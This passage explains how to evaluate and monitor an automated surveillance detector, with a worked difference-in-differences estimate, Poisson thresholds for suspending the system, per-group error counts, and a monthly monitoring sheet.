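A causal finding needs an estimate of what would have happened without the detector. The simplest method subtracts the change at similar sites from the change at the sites that have it:

effect = change with the detector − change without it

If theft falls by 20% in shops with cameras and 12% in the others, the estimated effect of the cameras is a fall of 8 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if theft would have followed the same trend in both groups without the cameras. Choosing at random which shops get cameras is the best way to make that likely.

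When Sainsbury's decided to put the cameras in up to 150 more stores, it could have drawn lots for which 75 got them first and compared those with the rest for six months, at almost no extra cost. Stock counts and injury records would measure the results better than the detector's own alerts. The company should also choose the main measure in advance and check whether theft rises in nearby shops, in case the cameras only move thieves elsewhere.

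### The monitoring sheet

A monitoring system is useless if staff can ignore it. Police in Northern Ireland have software that prompts officers to fill in a form after they use force, or to confirm that they didn't. Inspectors found more than 13,000 unanswered prompts, according to Police Professional's *PSNI can't account for thousands of use-of-force incidents* (2026). An operator can avoid this by setting the detector to return automatically to the reviewers-only stage if staff leave too many alerts unresolved.

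The operator also has to decide how many mistakes should trigger a suspension. If it expects an average of *m* mistakes a month and they happen independently, the chance of exactly *k* in one month is:

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Suppose tests suggest that staff will approach one innocent person a month on average. If that rate holds, two or three in a month won't be unusual, but there is only a 2% chance of four or more, so four is a sensible trigger for suspending the system. If the true rate rose to four a month, the operator would have a 57% chance of suspending it in the first month.

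Each group needs its own count, because the total could hide a problem that affects a minority. For a group that makes up a fifth of visitors, the expected number is 0.2 a month, and the chance of two or more is also about 2%. With five such groups, one of them would reach two by chance about once a year, which is acceptable for an early warning. Staff can record apparent ethnicity, sex and age band without keeping the person's name or face, and can estimate the make-up of the crowd from sample footage.

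The sheet below is based on that site. Someone outside the security team should complete it every month, but staff should suspend the system as soon as it reaches any count on the sheet. Suspension means returning to silent running or, for a gun detector, sending alerts only to reviewers, so that the operator can still collect the evidence needed to find the fault.

| Record | What to count | Suspend when |
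|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Confirmed, rejected, "cannot tell" and unresolved; hours offline | More than 5% are unresolved after a day |
| Outcomes | People watched, approached, refused entry, held or subjected to force; how many were innocent, and for how many minutes | Staff approach four innocent people in a month, or hold or use force on one |
| Outcomes by group | The same figures by apparent ethnicity, sex and age, and for disabled people | Staff approach two innocent people from a group that makes up a fifth of visitors |
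| Cancellations and overrides | Time to cancel, receipt, time to release and the reason | One responder acts on a cancelled alert, or one exit fails to open |
| Complaints | Received, upheld and still open after seven days | Two upheld complaints in a month, or one about a mistake the operator had said it had fixed |
| Benefit | Real threats found that staff would probably have missed | None by the review date, in which case the operator ends the trial |
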